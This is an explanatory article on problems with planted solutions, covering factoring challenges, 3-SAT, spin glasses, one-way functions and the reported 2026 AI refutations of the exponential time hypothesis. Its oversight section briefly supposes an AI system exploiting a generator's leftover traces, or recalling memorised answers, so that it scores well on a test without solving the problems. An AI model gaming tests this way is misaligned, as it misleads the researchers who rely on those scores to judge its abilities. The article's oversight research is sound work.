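# Problems built to be hard with an answer known in advance: planted solutions and cryptographic challenges

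## How can anyone know the answer to a problem that nobody can solve?

In a problem with a planted solution, the maker chooses the answer first and builds the question around it. For example, someone can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and publish only the product, 2,021,027. That person knows the factors, but anyone else has to search for them. Dividing by each prime in order, starting with 2, reaches 1,009 on the 169th attempt. If the secret primes have 150 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in far less than a second, but the same search would take more than 10^146 divisions. Much better methods exist, but MathWorld's *RSA Number* notes that recovering two large primes from their product can be extremely difficult even though multiplying them is trivial.

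Cryptographers rely on these problems to protect messages, and publish some as challenges to find out how much work an attack takes. Physicists and computer scientists use them to compare algorithms. Researchers could also use them to test AI systems on tasks beyond human ability, because the maker of a problem can grade an answer without being able to solve the problem.

In the example, the number 2,021,027 is an instance, or one concrete problem. The procedure that picked the primes and multiplied them is the generator, which usually starts from secret random choices. A solver is any person, program or AI system that looks for the answer given only the instance. A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, here by multiplying the proposed factors and comparing the result with the published number. Making an instance and checking an answer take much less computation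 than solving, and the gap widens with size. When the primes double in length, school multiplication takes about four times as many steps, while the number of steps in the search is roughly squared. A product of two primes has only one correct factorization, but other problems have many correct answers. Their checkers have to test a proposal against the instance itself, since a solver may find a valid answer that the maker never thought of.

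### Finding and checking

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a fast way to find one. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this number have a factor below 1,500?" Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) uses Sudoku as an everyday comparison, where filling the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, which has been open for 55 years.

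The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a logic formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the solver has to make every clause true at once. A formula with three clauses might read:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Three variables allow eight combinations of true and false, and each clause here rules out exactly one of them. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false. Five combinations satisfy every clause, including x true with y and z false. A generator can plant that combination by choosing it first and then writing only clauses that it satisfies, although doing this without leaving traces is harder than it sounds.

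Checking an answer stays easy as formulas grow, because the checker only reads through the clauses. Trying every combination gets much harder, because each new variable doubles the number of combinations. The Polytechnic's *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021) shows this doubling with a branching tree, and 300 variables already allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Real solvers avoid most of the tree. In unit propagation, for example, a program that has made all but one part of a clause false can conclude, without guessing, that the remaining part must be true. The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to how long a good solver will take.

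3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them, from scheduling a college's exams to checking a circuit design. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula, though the formulas a particular generator produces may still be easy. Most short formulas, like the one above, are trivial. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and few researchers expect anyone to.

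Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), a leading complexity theorist, put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% a few weeks earlier, when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, and raised it a point after both released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. According to Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows like n log log n / √(log n), slower than any fixed multiple of n. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as dead. UA.News'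 *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams is to verify the proof; Impagliazzo and Paturi helped propose the hypothesis in 1999.

The claimed saving appears only at enormous sizes. Even for a million variables, the exponent is still about 0.97 million, assuming logarithms to base 2 and a value of one for the formula's unspecified constant. A proof that P equals NP could have just as little practical effect. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, told Axios that it would leave almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". Anyone who wants hard test problems has to consider how long actual solvers take on actual instances, and the theory of P and NP gives only loose guidance about that.

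### Why oversight research wants such problems

Oversight means that people, possibly helped by weaker AI systems, judge and correct an AI system's work. Much training depends on it, since developers reward outputs that people or answer keys mark as good. The marking gets less reliable as the work gets harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that people who have doctorates, or are studying for them, can get as many as 40% of difficult science questions with objective answers wrong.

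*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a system for work that people cannot supervise well. One is to break the work into pieces that people can supervise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) observes that these methods usually exploit some special structure in the problem, such as the fact that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The other way, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train the system on easier tasks that can be marked reliably and trust it to do well on harder ones.

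Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, a language model shown third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one shown college problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy tasks with good solutions, then used it to score, step by step, a model's attempts at hard tasks without solutions as the model trained further. The model generalized better than one trained only to imitate the easy solutions.

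But college problems come with answer keys, which the experimenters withheld from the model and then used to score it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* likens its unlabelled tasks to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, but nobody can compute such a score for a question that is still open. An experimenter who trained a system on work that people can mark would have no way to tell whether the training had carried over to work that they can't.

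With planted solutions, a researcher could train a system on small instances that people can solve and confirm, then test it on instances far beyond what any person could solve and mark its answers with the generator's key or a checker. The score would not depend on human judgement of the hard answers. But if the system fails on every hard instance, the researcher learns very little, so the instances have to get harder in steps small enough to show where the system stops succeeding.

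Ordinary benchmarks are running into the same problem. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, whereas the model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as soon as they appeared. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people cannot do at least one of four things: reliably write questions that challenge the best models, verify reference answers, evaluate whole solutions, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. A generator with planted answers removes the need for a human question-writer and supplies the reference answer, but its instances may not be as hard as their labels indicate.

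### Known, checkable and uncheckable answers

"Nobody can solve it" covers several situations, and what a researcher can measure depends on which one obtains.

Someone who creates a number by multiplying two primes knows its factors. The maker can be certain that a solution exists, produce as many new instances as the test requires, and check partial answers that nobody else could verify, such as the leading digits of the smaller factor. But someone has to keep the factors secret. Sometimes a secret like this also makes quick checking possible. A time-lock puzzle forces a solver through a long chain of computing steps, but its maker can use the secret to confirm the result at once, while an outsider may have to repeat the whole chain.

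RSA Data Security, a cryptography company, began publishing the original RSA challenge numbers in 1991 to measure how hard factoring was, and reportedly destroyed the factors after generating the numbers. So nobody knew the answers, but anyone could check a proposed one by multiplying the factors and testing that they were prime, which is far easier than finding them. Teams had factored the numbers of 100 to 140 digits by 1999. A sceptic can also use such numbers to test a claimed fast factoring method without examining the method itself. This kind of test is less conclusive for a random 3-SAT formula with no planted solution, because a solver that finds no solution may have failed or the formula may not have one.

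Other problems have neither a known answer nor an easy way to check one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University: "the paper is not written for humans".

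Formal proof can move a mathematical claim out of this group. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. It came with about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis within a day, although no human yet fully understood the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for solving the problem, had not decided whether to award it. The certificate covers correctness relative to a precise statement, and someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Research plans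 and policy recommendations have no such statement to check.

People may be able to check an alleged mistake in an answer even when nobody can check the whole answer. Marro and colleagues build their method on this. One model answers, other models look for errors, and a human judge rules only on narrow points, such as whether a counterexample refutes a lemma. An upheld objection proves the answer wrong, but an answer that survives could still be wrong, since a sharper critic might have found an error.

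Planting can provide a known answer even when proposed answers are generally hard to check, as with spin glasses in physics. A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet in which each site on a grid has a value of +1 or −1. Each link between neighbours adds to or subtracts from the total energy, depending on the link's sign and whether the two values agree. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. It is easy to compute an arrangement's energy, but generally hard to know that no other arrangement has a lower one. Hamze, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *From Near to Eternity*, divide a three-dimensional grid into small cubes that share corners but no links. They choose the links in each cube so that setting every site to +1 gives that cube its lowest possible energy. Since the total energy is the sum over the cubes, it cannot fall below the sum of their minima, and the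 all-plus arrangement reaches that sum. To disguise this solution, they pick a random arrangement and flip the sign of every link whose two ends differ in it. This makes the random arrangement the new solution without changing the lowest energy, so they know that energy for certain and can check any proposal against it.

### What a scale of difficulty needs

Besides known answers, a study of easy-to-hard generalization needs a way to adjust difficulty, a reliable ranking of problems from easy to hard, problems that can't be solved by shortcuts, and some relevance to the tasks people want to oversee.

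A dial is a setting that researchers choose before generating an instance to adjust its difficulty in small steps, from trivial to unsolvable in practice. For products of two primes, the natural dial is the product's length. Hamze and colleagues adjust difficulty by changing the mix of cube types, which differ in how many lowest-energy arrangements they have. They report a range from fairly easy to many orders of magnitude harder than ordinary random spin glasses, and could generate hundreds of instances at any level in that range within seconds.

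The order is reliable if an instance with a higher setting is harder, including for solvers that nobody has yet tried. Length alone does not guarantee this, because if a 600-digit number has a small factor, that factor can be found immediately. Tuning instances until one program slows down is not enough either. Hamze and colleagues object that theory gives no reason to expect such difficulty to carry over to other methods, so they ran several algorithms on their own instances. Their results are decent evidence about those algorithms, but the order of difficulty could still be different for an AI system that finds another method. Human ratings have a similar limitation, because a college problem is harder than a third-grade problem for people but may not be for a machine. Marro and colleagues infer difficulty from which models fail on which questions, so their ranking is available only after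 the test and depends on the models tested.

A shortcut uses traces left by the generator to reach the answer without solving the intended problem. Some earlier methods for spin glasses built an instance by adding together overlapping loops that all had the same hidden solution. Where two loops shared a link, their contributions often reinforced each other, so the link became stronger and pulled its two sites towards their values in the solution. Hamze and colleagues call these traces "hints", and the instances tended to be too easy. Their cubes share no links, which removes this kind of hint, though a generator may leave others that its makers have not noticed. On a test of AI systems, a shortcut inflates the score and can make a system that has learned to use the generator's traces look like one that has learned to solve hard problems.

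Relevance is the hardest of the four to establish, because it can't be determined from the properties of the instances. Success on a planted problem is clearly defined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about "fuzzy" research tasks, whose results people may have no dependable way to judge, and it asks for evidence that performance on tasks with good supervision reliably transfers to them. The paper also counts writing as a fuzzy task, though one on which people can give a reliable training signal, so fuzziness alone is not the obstacle. A perfectly graded series of factoring problems could show how far a system's factoring extends beyond its training, but we would still need evidence from research tasks to know whether its research judgement extends in the same way.

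## Can anyone guarantee that such a problem is hard for every solver?

No, nobody has proved that any generator's instances are hard for every solver, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Suppose a generator turns secret random bits r into an instance x. A solver can ask whether some r that starts with 0 produces x. Anyone could confirm a "yes" by running the generator on such an r, so the question is in NP, and if P equals NP, a fast algorithm answers it. The solver sets the first bit to 0 if the answer is yes and to 1 if it is no, then finds the remaining bits the same way, with one question per bit. Running the generator on the completed r gives the answer to x. Claiming that a planted problem is hard for every polynomial-time solver therefore assumes at least that P and NP differ.

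### What a claim of hardness can cover

No particular number is hard to factor for every solver. For any product of two 150-digit primes, there is a two-line program that prints those primes and so solves the problem instantly. That program counts as a solver even if nobody knows which program it is. Phillip Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006) discusses the same difficulty for hash functions. A hash function compresses long inputs into short outputs, so two inputs with the same output must exist, and so must a program that prints them, even if nobody can write it down. An AI system can become such a program by accident, because the factors of many RSA challenge numbers are on the web and a model may recall them from its training data.

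A program can solve any fixed instance by storing its answer, so theorists make claims about a distribution of instances instead. They fix the generator and ask how often a solver succeeds on a fresh random instance. If the generator multiplies two random 150-digit primes, it has more than 10^147 primes to choose from, so a program that stores the factors of a trillion products covers almost none of the possible instances. A problem that stays hard under this test has average-case hardness. Worst-case hardness is weaker, since it requires only that every fast algorithm fails on some instances, which may be very rare. For certain lattice problems, random instances are provably as hard as the worst instances of a related problem, but the hardness of those worst instances is itself an assumption.

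Even a proof about a distribution would normally be asymptotic. It would show how the work grows as instances get larger, but not how much work a given size requires. A programmer could add a table of answers for every instance up to 1,000 bits without changing the algorithm's rate of growth. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but needs 10^200 steps at n = 100, while one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential but needs only 1,024 steps at n = 10,000. To judge whether a 2,048-bit product is too hard to factor, researchers have to rely on a hardness estimate, a forecast of the work needed at that size. They make these forecasts by running the best known algorithms on smaller instances and extrapolating, so the forecasts can't account for an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

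### Known answers and one-way functions

In its standard form, the assumption behind planted problems is that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time algorithm given f(r), for a random r, almost always fails to find any input with that output. "Almost always" means that the chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every fixed c as the length n of r grows. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function.

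Hard problems with known answers exist exactly when one-way functions do. Suppose a generator G turns random bits r into an instance x and an answer w that is always correct, and no fast solver can find a correct answer from x alone, except with tiny probability. Let f(r) be the instance x without the answer. This function is easy to compute by running G. An algorithm that inverted f would take x and return some r′ from which G also produces x. Even if r′ differs from the r that the maker used, running G on r′ gives a correct answer to x. A fast algorithm for inverting f would therefore give a fast solver, which contradicts the assumption, so f is one-way. The argument holds even if outsiders have no way to check answers.

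Conversely, suppose f is one-way. The maker draws a random r, computes x = f(r), publishes x, and asks for an input that f maps to x. The maker knows one answer, r, and anyone can check a proposed answer by applying f. No efficient solver can succeed often, because that would mean inverting f.

Taking problems from physics or logic instead of cryptography therefore doesn't avoid the assumption that one-way functions exist, because any method of making hard instances with known answers gives a one-way function. Conversely, a one-way function f yields hard 3-SAT formulas with planted solutions. The translation used to prove 3-SAT NP-complete turns the statement "f(r) = x" into a formula whose variables stand for the bits of r and the intermediate steps of the computation. Such formulas are highly structured, though, and look very different from random ones.

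A maker can build a hard problem even from a generator whose instances fast solvers usually solve. If every fast solver fails on at least 1% of instances, the maker can bundle 1,000 independent instances and ask for all the answers. A solver that handled each instance separately, with a 99% chance of getting it right, would solve the whole bundle about once in 23,000 attempts. A theorem that goes back to Andrew Yao (1982) extends this conclusion to solvers that attack the bundle as a whole.

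### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Even if P and NP differ, one-way functions might not exist. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what anyone had proved. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer.

| World | What holds there | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
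|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something just as useful in practice is true | No, because Gauss can solve anything whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | Some instances are hard, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | No, because the teacher would have to work as hard as Gauss |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but one-way functions don't exist | No, because the teacher can't solve the hard problems either |
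| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists, so strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes, and the teacher can share the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only Algorithmica. It would leave open Heuristica, where no fast algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula, but whatever practical generator a test-maker uses, a fast solver can handle nearly all the formulas it produces.

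Impagliazzo thought Pessiland the worst of the five worlds, because people there have problems they can't solve but can't use them for cryptography. A test-maker in Pessiland could produce formulas in seconds that no solver could handle, but could never produce such formulas together with their answers. There would be fast methods for factoring products of primes, inverting hash functions, and solving the problems from any cleverer generator that came with an answer key. The test-maker would be left with unplanted formulas, which may have no solution.

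Cryptographers generally assume that we live in Cryptomania. Their evidence is that many people have tried for decades to break the leading schemes and failed.

If one-way functions exist, we can write down a specific function that is one. Leonid Levin's universal function, which he found in the 1980s, splits its input into a program and some data, runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps (say, the square of the data's length), and outputs the program together with the result. If any one-way function exists, there is one that finishes within this limit, because adding unused bits to the input makes a polynomial running time small compared with the input's length. If that function's program is 1,000 bits long, a random input to the universal function begins with it with probability 2^-1000. This probability is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the inputs get longer. Every fast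 solver therefore fails on at least roughly that share of inputs, and bundling many independent inputs into one problem turns this into failure on almost all problems.

The bundle would need more than 2^1000 copies, or about 10^301. Levin's function gives a kind of guarantee, since anyone who could break it could break every other one-way function, but nobody could ever use it to make a test problem.

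Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a certain problem, which involves no planting, is slightly hard on average. The problem is to compute the exact length of the shortest program that prints a random n-bit string within t(n) steps, where t is some fixed polynomial. A solver can usually guess this length to within a few bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings, so most strings need a program of length close to n. "Slightly hard" means that, for some fixed c, every fast algorithm gets the exact length wrong on at least a 1/n^c share of strings.

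For one half of the proof, the test-maker picks a random length and a random program of that length, runs the program for t(n) steps, and publishes the length and the output. Someone who could invert this function could find the length of the shortest program for a string by trying the lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stopping at the first one for which the inverter returned a program that prints the string. The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which anyone can build from a one-way function. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from a random one. Such a string has a short program (the generator plus the seed) and a truly random string almost never does, so a fast way to compute exact shortest-program lengths would distinguish the two. The theorem leaves open whether one-way functions exist, but it shows that making hard problems with known answers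 depends on how hard it is to compute these lengths for strings with no planted answer.

### A hypothesis that lasted 27 years

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999, building on their work with Francis Zane. ETH is stronger than P≠NP and could be false even if P≠NP is true, because P≠NP would still allow an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^√n steps.

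Researchers valued ETH because it gave them sharp limits for other problems, such as finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. In his Computational Complexity post, Fortnow explains that under ETH, no method of finding a clique of size k among n points could be essentially better than trying every set of k points. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

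On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had proved the exponential time hypothesis false, and Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof a few hours later. GeekWeek reports that both companies' models had arrived at their proofs on 16 October. Each company published its proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* quotes Impagliazzo as saying he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process".

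The evidence for ETH had been much like the evidence for one-way functions. Able people had looked for a better algorithm and hadn't found one, even though a faster 3-SAT algorithm would have made many of their careers. After 27 years, two AI systems each found one on the same day.

OpenAI handled the release differently from its earlier ones. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to do this for ETH. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that participants are unpaid and may publish whatever they conclude, and that OpenAI has promised to fund a conference on the result. Some academics objected to a company choosing who examines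 its work.

Without waiting for the group, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote their own versions of the proof within two days, giving up the best bounds to simplify the argument. The group had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). In later papers on the consequences, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state flatly that the hypothesis is false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes "if the reported bounds hold". The Lean checks and the human rewrites make a fatal error unlikely. They are stronger evidence than the agreement between the companies, since two very similar proofs could share a mistake.

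### How the algorithm works, and when it would help

The new algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which also shows whether it has any. Counting would be easy if the variables could be divided into groups so that no clause mixed variables from different groups. With 100 variables in two groups of 50, a solver could count the solutions for each group, trying at most 2^50 combinations per group, and multiply the two counts. Hard formulas don't split like this. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain how one version of OpenAI's algorithm gets around this. It uses a parameter T to change the formula gradually, so that the formula splits at certain values of T, and then works back to the original formula at T = 0.

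They illustrate this with two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z). Five of the eight combinations of x, y and z satisfy both. The clauses share y, so the formula doesn't split. Each clause can be written as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. If the blend (1 − T)y + Tz replaces y in the second clause, multiplying the two polynomials and adding up the results over all eight combinations gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits. Three of the four combinations of x and y satisfy the first clause and one value of z satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is a straight line in T with slope −2, so going from T = 1 back to T = 0 raises it from 3 to 5, the correct count.

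In a large formula the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs many splitting points, or many rates of change at each point. The splits are also imperfect, because each group must provide the others with a few summaries of its variables, such as how many are true. Smaller groups need more summaries, and the work of computing the rates of change grows quickly. OpenAI's system found a way to balance these demands so that the total work grows slightly more slowly than any exponential. Both companies got their best bound with another method, which combines tables of numbers along the links of a network.

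That bound is 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), where the O allows for an unstated constant factor. This example assumes a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms. For n = 2^256, log n is 256, its square root is 16, and log log n is 8, so the exponent is 8n/16, or n/2. A formula therefore needs 2^256 variables to halve the exponent of exhaustive search. That is about 10^77, or roughly one variable for every thousand atoms in the observable universe. Cutting the exponent to a quarter requires about 2^1,900 variables. With 65,536 variables, the bound gives an exponent of exactly n, which is no saving over exhaustive search.

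Exhaustive search is also a weak baseline. In 2019, Hansen, Kaplan, Zamir and Zwick published a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about 2^(0.39n) steps. With a constant of 1, the new bound would beat it only beyond roughly 2^560 variables.

The actual constants are much larger than 1. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound beats exhaustive search only beyond about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, beyond 10^126 if it is 3, and beyond 10^3,517 if it is 10. They then trace the constants through OpenAI's proof. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) traces the constants through Anthropic's proof and also improves parts of the algorithm.

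| Algorithm and type of formula | Rival method | Size at which the proved bound starts to win | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, number of clauses at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables | Exhaustive search | More than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses together | Dias and Lima |
| OpenAI, random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable | Exhaustive search | More than 2^(5 × 10^11) variables | Dias and Lima |
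| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | Best known counting algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses, about 2^420 after improvements | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | Best known counting algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, 2^(8.6 × 10^9) after improvements (estimates) | Majdoddin |

In the first row, just writing down the number of variables and clauses would take a billion binary digits. These are sizes at which a gain is proven, and an algorithm can run faster than its proven bound. But when Dias and Lima counted one of the main parts of the work exactly in small cases, the exponent came within 10 to 13% of the estimate, so there seems to be little slack in that part. Majdoddin wrote his paper with Anthropic's Claude models and takes responsibility for its content. At least one of his figures has outside support, since Tulsyan also arrives at 2^33,858 in a separate note. Majdoddin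 also argues that better constants won't make the approach practical, because no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

The refutation therefore doesn't change how long it takes to solve a 3-SAT formula of any practical size. The danger to someone who uses these formulas as test problems is a method that solves them quickly at ordinary sizes, which could be found without contradicting any asymptotic hypothesis.

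### What researchers assume now

Brunner and colleagues suggest returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm can solve formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero. This rules out an exponent such as L^0.99 but allows L/log L. The new algorithms save less than any fixed power of L, so they don't refute the older hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many limits derived from ETH also follow from this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

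Some of the old results depended on differences of a single logarithmic factor, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too imprecise to support them. Molter describes a replacement, proposed by Szeider, that preserves them. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one point from every row of a k × k grid in which some of the points are linked. There are k^k ways to choose the points, so exhaustive search has an exponent proportional to k log k. Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis states that no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly. The obvious translations of this problem into a logic formula have either too many variables or clauses that get longer as k grows, and in either case the new algorithms offer no known gain on general instances.

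Until October, this assumption was justified as a consequence of ETH. Szeider now assumes it directly. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true even though ETH is false, but the argument from ETH no longer supports them. Majdoddin observes that the refutations also disprove the related Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which concerned the largest number of clauses that can be true at once.

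### What it means for cryptography

ETH was a claim about the hardest formulas of each size and about the exact rate at which the work grows. A one-way function needs random instances to be hard, and it only needs the work to outgrow every polynomial. The new bound is far above any polynomial, so one-way functions can exist just as well without ETH. Nor would ETH have been enough to guarantee them, since it could have been true in Heuristica or Pessiland. NDTV reports that the result does not directly break existing encryption, and Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences. (Proposed attacks on lattice problems that build on the result come up later, with the lattice challenges.)

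An attacker could translate the search for a secret key into a 3-SAT formula and run the new algorithms on it, but the formula needs variables for the intermediate steps of the encryption as well as for the key. Suppose that a cipher with a 128-bit key becomes a formula with 100,000 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound is about 2^99,500 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. Fortnow gives the same reason why the result doesn't provide faster algorithms for two other famous NP-complete problems, Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman Problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps. Fast algorithms for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), with an exponent smaller than every fixed power of n, and the new algorithms are far slower than that.

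## Can a solution be hidden in a logic formula without leaving a trace?

The simplest way to plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula leaves a trace that anyone can find by counting. The maker picks a secret assignment of true or false to each variable. A program then draws random clauses, each with three different variables and a random choice of which to negate, and discards every clause that the secret assignment violates. The remaining clauses form the formula, so the secret assignment satisfies it.

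A literal is a variable or its negation as it appears in a clause. Any three variables allow eight patterns of negation, and the secret assignment violates only the one that makes all three literals false. Excluding that pattern leaves seven, and each literal is true in four of them and false in three. A literal therefore agrees with the secret assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%. If x appears more often without a negation than with one, x is probably true in the secret assignment, and a solver can guess the value of every variable by the same majority vote.

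How well the vote works depends on how many clauses there are. Large random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never have one above it. The hardest random formulas lie near this satisfiability threshold. Physicists calculated the value 4.27 with methods that are not fully rigorous. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved in 2015 that a sharp threshold exists when clauses are long enough, but their proof doesn't cover 3-SAT.

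With 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 12.8 times. On average, 7.3 of these appearances agree with the secret assignment and 5.5 disagree, so chance can easily reverse the majority for a given variable. A majority vote with ties broken by coin toss gets about 69% of the variables right, which is a much better start than the 50% from a random guess. With 100 appearances per variable, the vote gets about 92% right. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that a majority vote can solve naively planted formulas in linear time. They add that such formulas are usually easy for local search, which starts from some assignment and keeps changing single variables to satisfy more clauses.

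### Balancing the literals

The maker can defeat the vote by keeping some kinds of clause more often than others. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the shares of clauses in which the secret assignment makes exactly one, two or three literals true. Naive planting gives 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so a clause has 12/7 true literals on average. If the maker chooses the shares so that

p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3 = 3/2,

half of all literals agree with the secret assignment and the vote is no better than a coin toss. For each clause, the generator draws the number of true literals with these probabilities and then places the negations at random to match. Since the shares also add up to 1, the maker has only one free choice. Once p2 is fixed, p1 is 3/4 − p2/2 and p3 is 1/4 − p2/2.

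One way to meet the condition is to hide an assignment together with its opposite, in which every variable is flipped. Dimitris Achlioptas, Haixia Jia and Cristopher Moore proposed this in 2004. A clause that both assignments satisfy can't have three true literals or three false ones, because one of the assignments would then violate it. Of the six patterns left, three have one true literal and three have two, so p1 = p2 = 1/2 and p3 = 0.

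Pairs of literals still reveal information about the planted solution. In a clause with one or two true literals, exactly one of the three pairs has matching values, so two literals from the same clause match only a third of the time. In an unplanted formula, they would match half the time under any assignment chosen in advance. A single pair reveals nothing about either variable alone, but a solver can combine the evidence from many clauses.

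The other extreme is p2 = 0, which gives p1 = 3/4 and p3 = 1/4. Every clause then has an odd number of true literals. For any two literals in a clause, each of the four combinations of true and false occurs a quarter of the time, as with two fair coin tosses. A clause's literals therefore reveal nothing about the hidden solution unless all three are considered together.

These parity clauses, also called XOR clauses, hide the solution best from local statistics, yet a solver can find it with school algebra. Suppose the clause (x or y or not z) has an odd number of true literals. With 1 for true and 0 for false, x + y + (1 − z) is odd, so x + y + z is even. Every clause gives a similar equation, in which only odd and even matter. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves a system with 1,000 unknowns in roughly a billion elementary steps, which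 takes a computer about a second. A solver that doesn't know the maker used parity clauses can still try the equations and test whether the result satisfies the formula.

### Quiet planting

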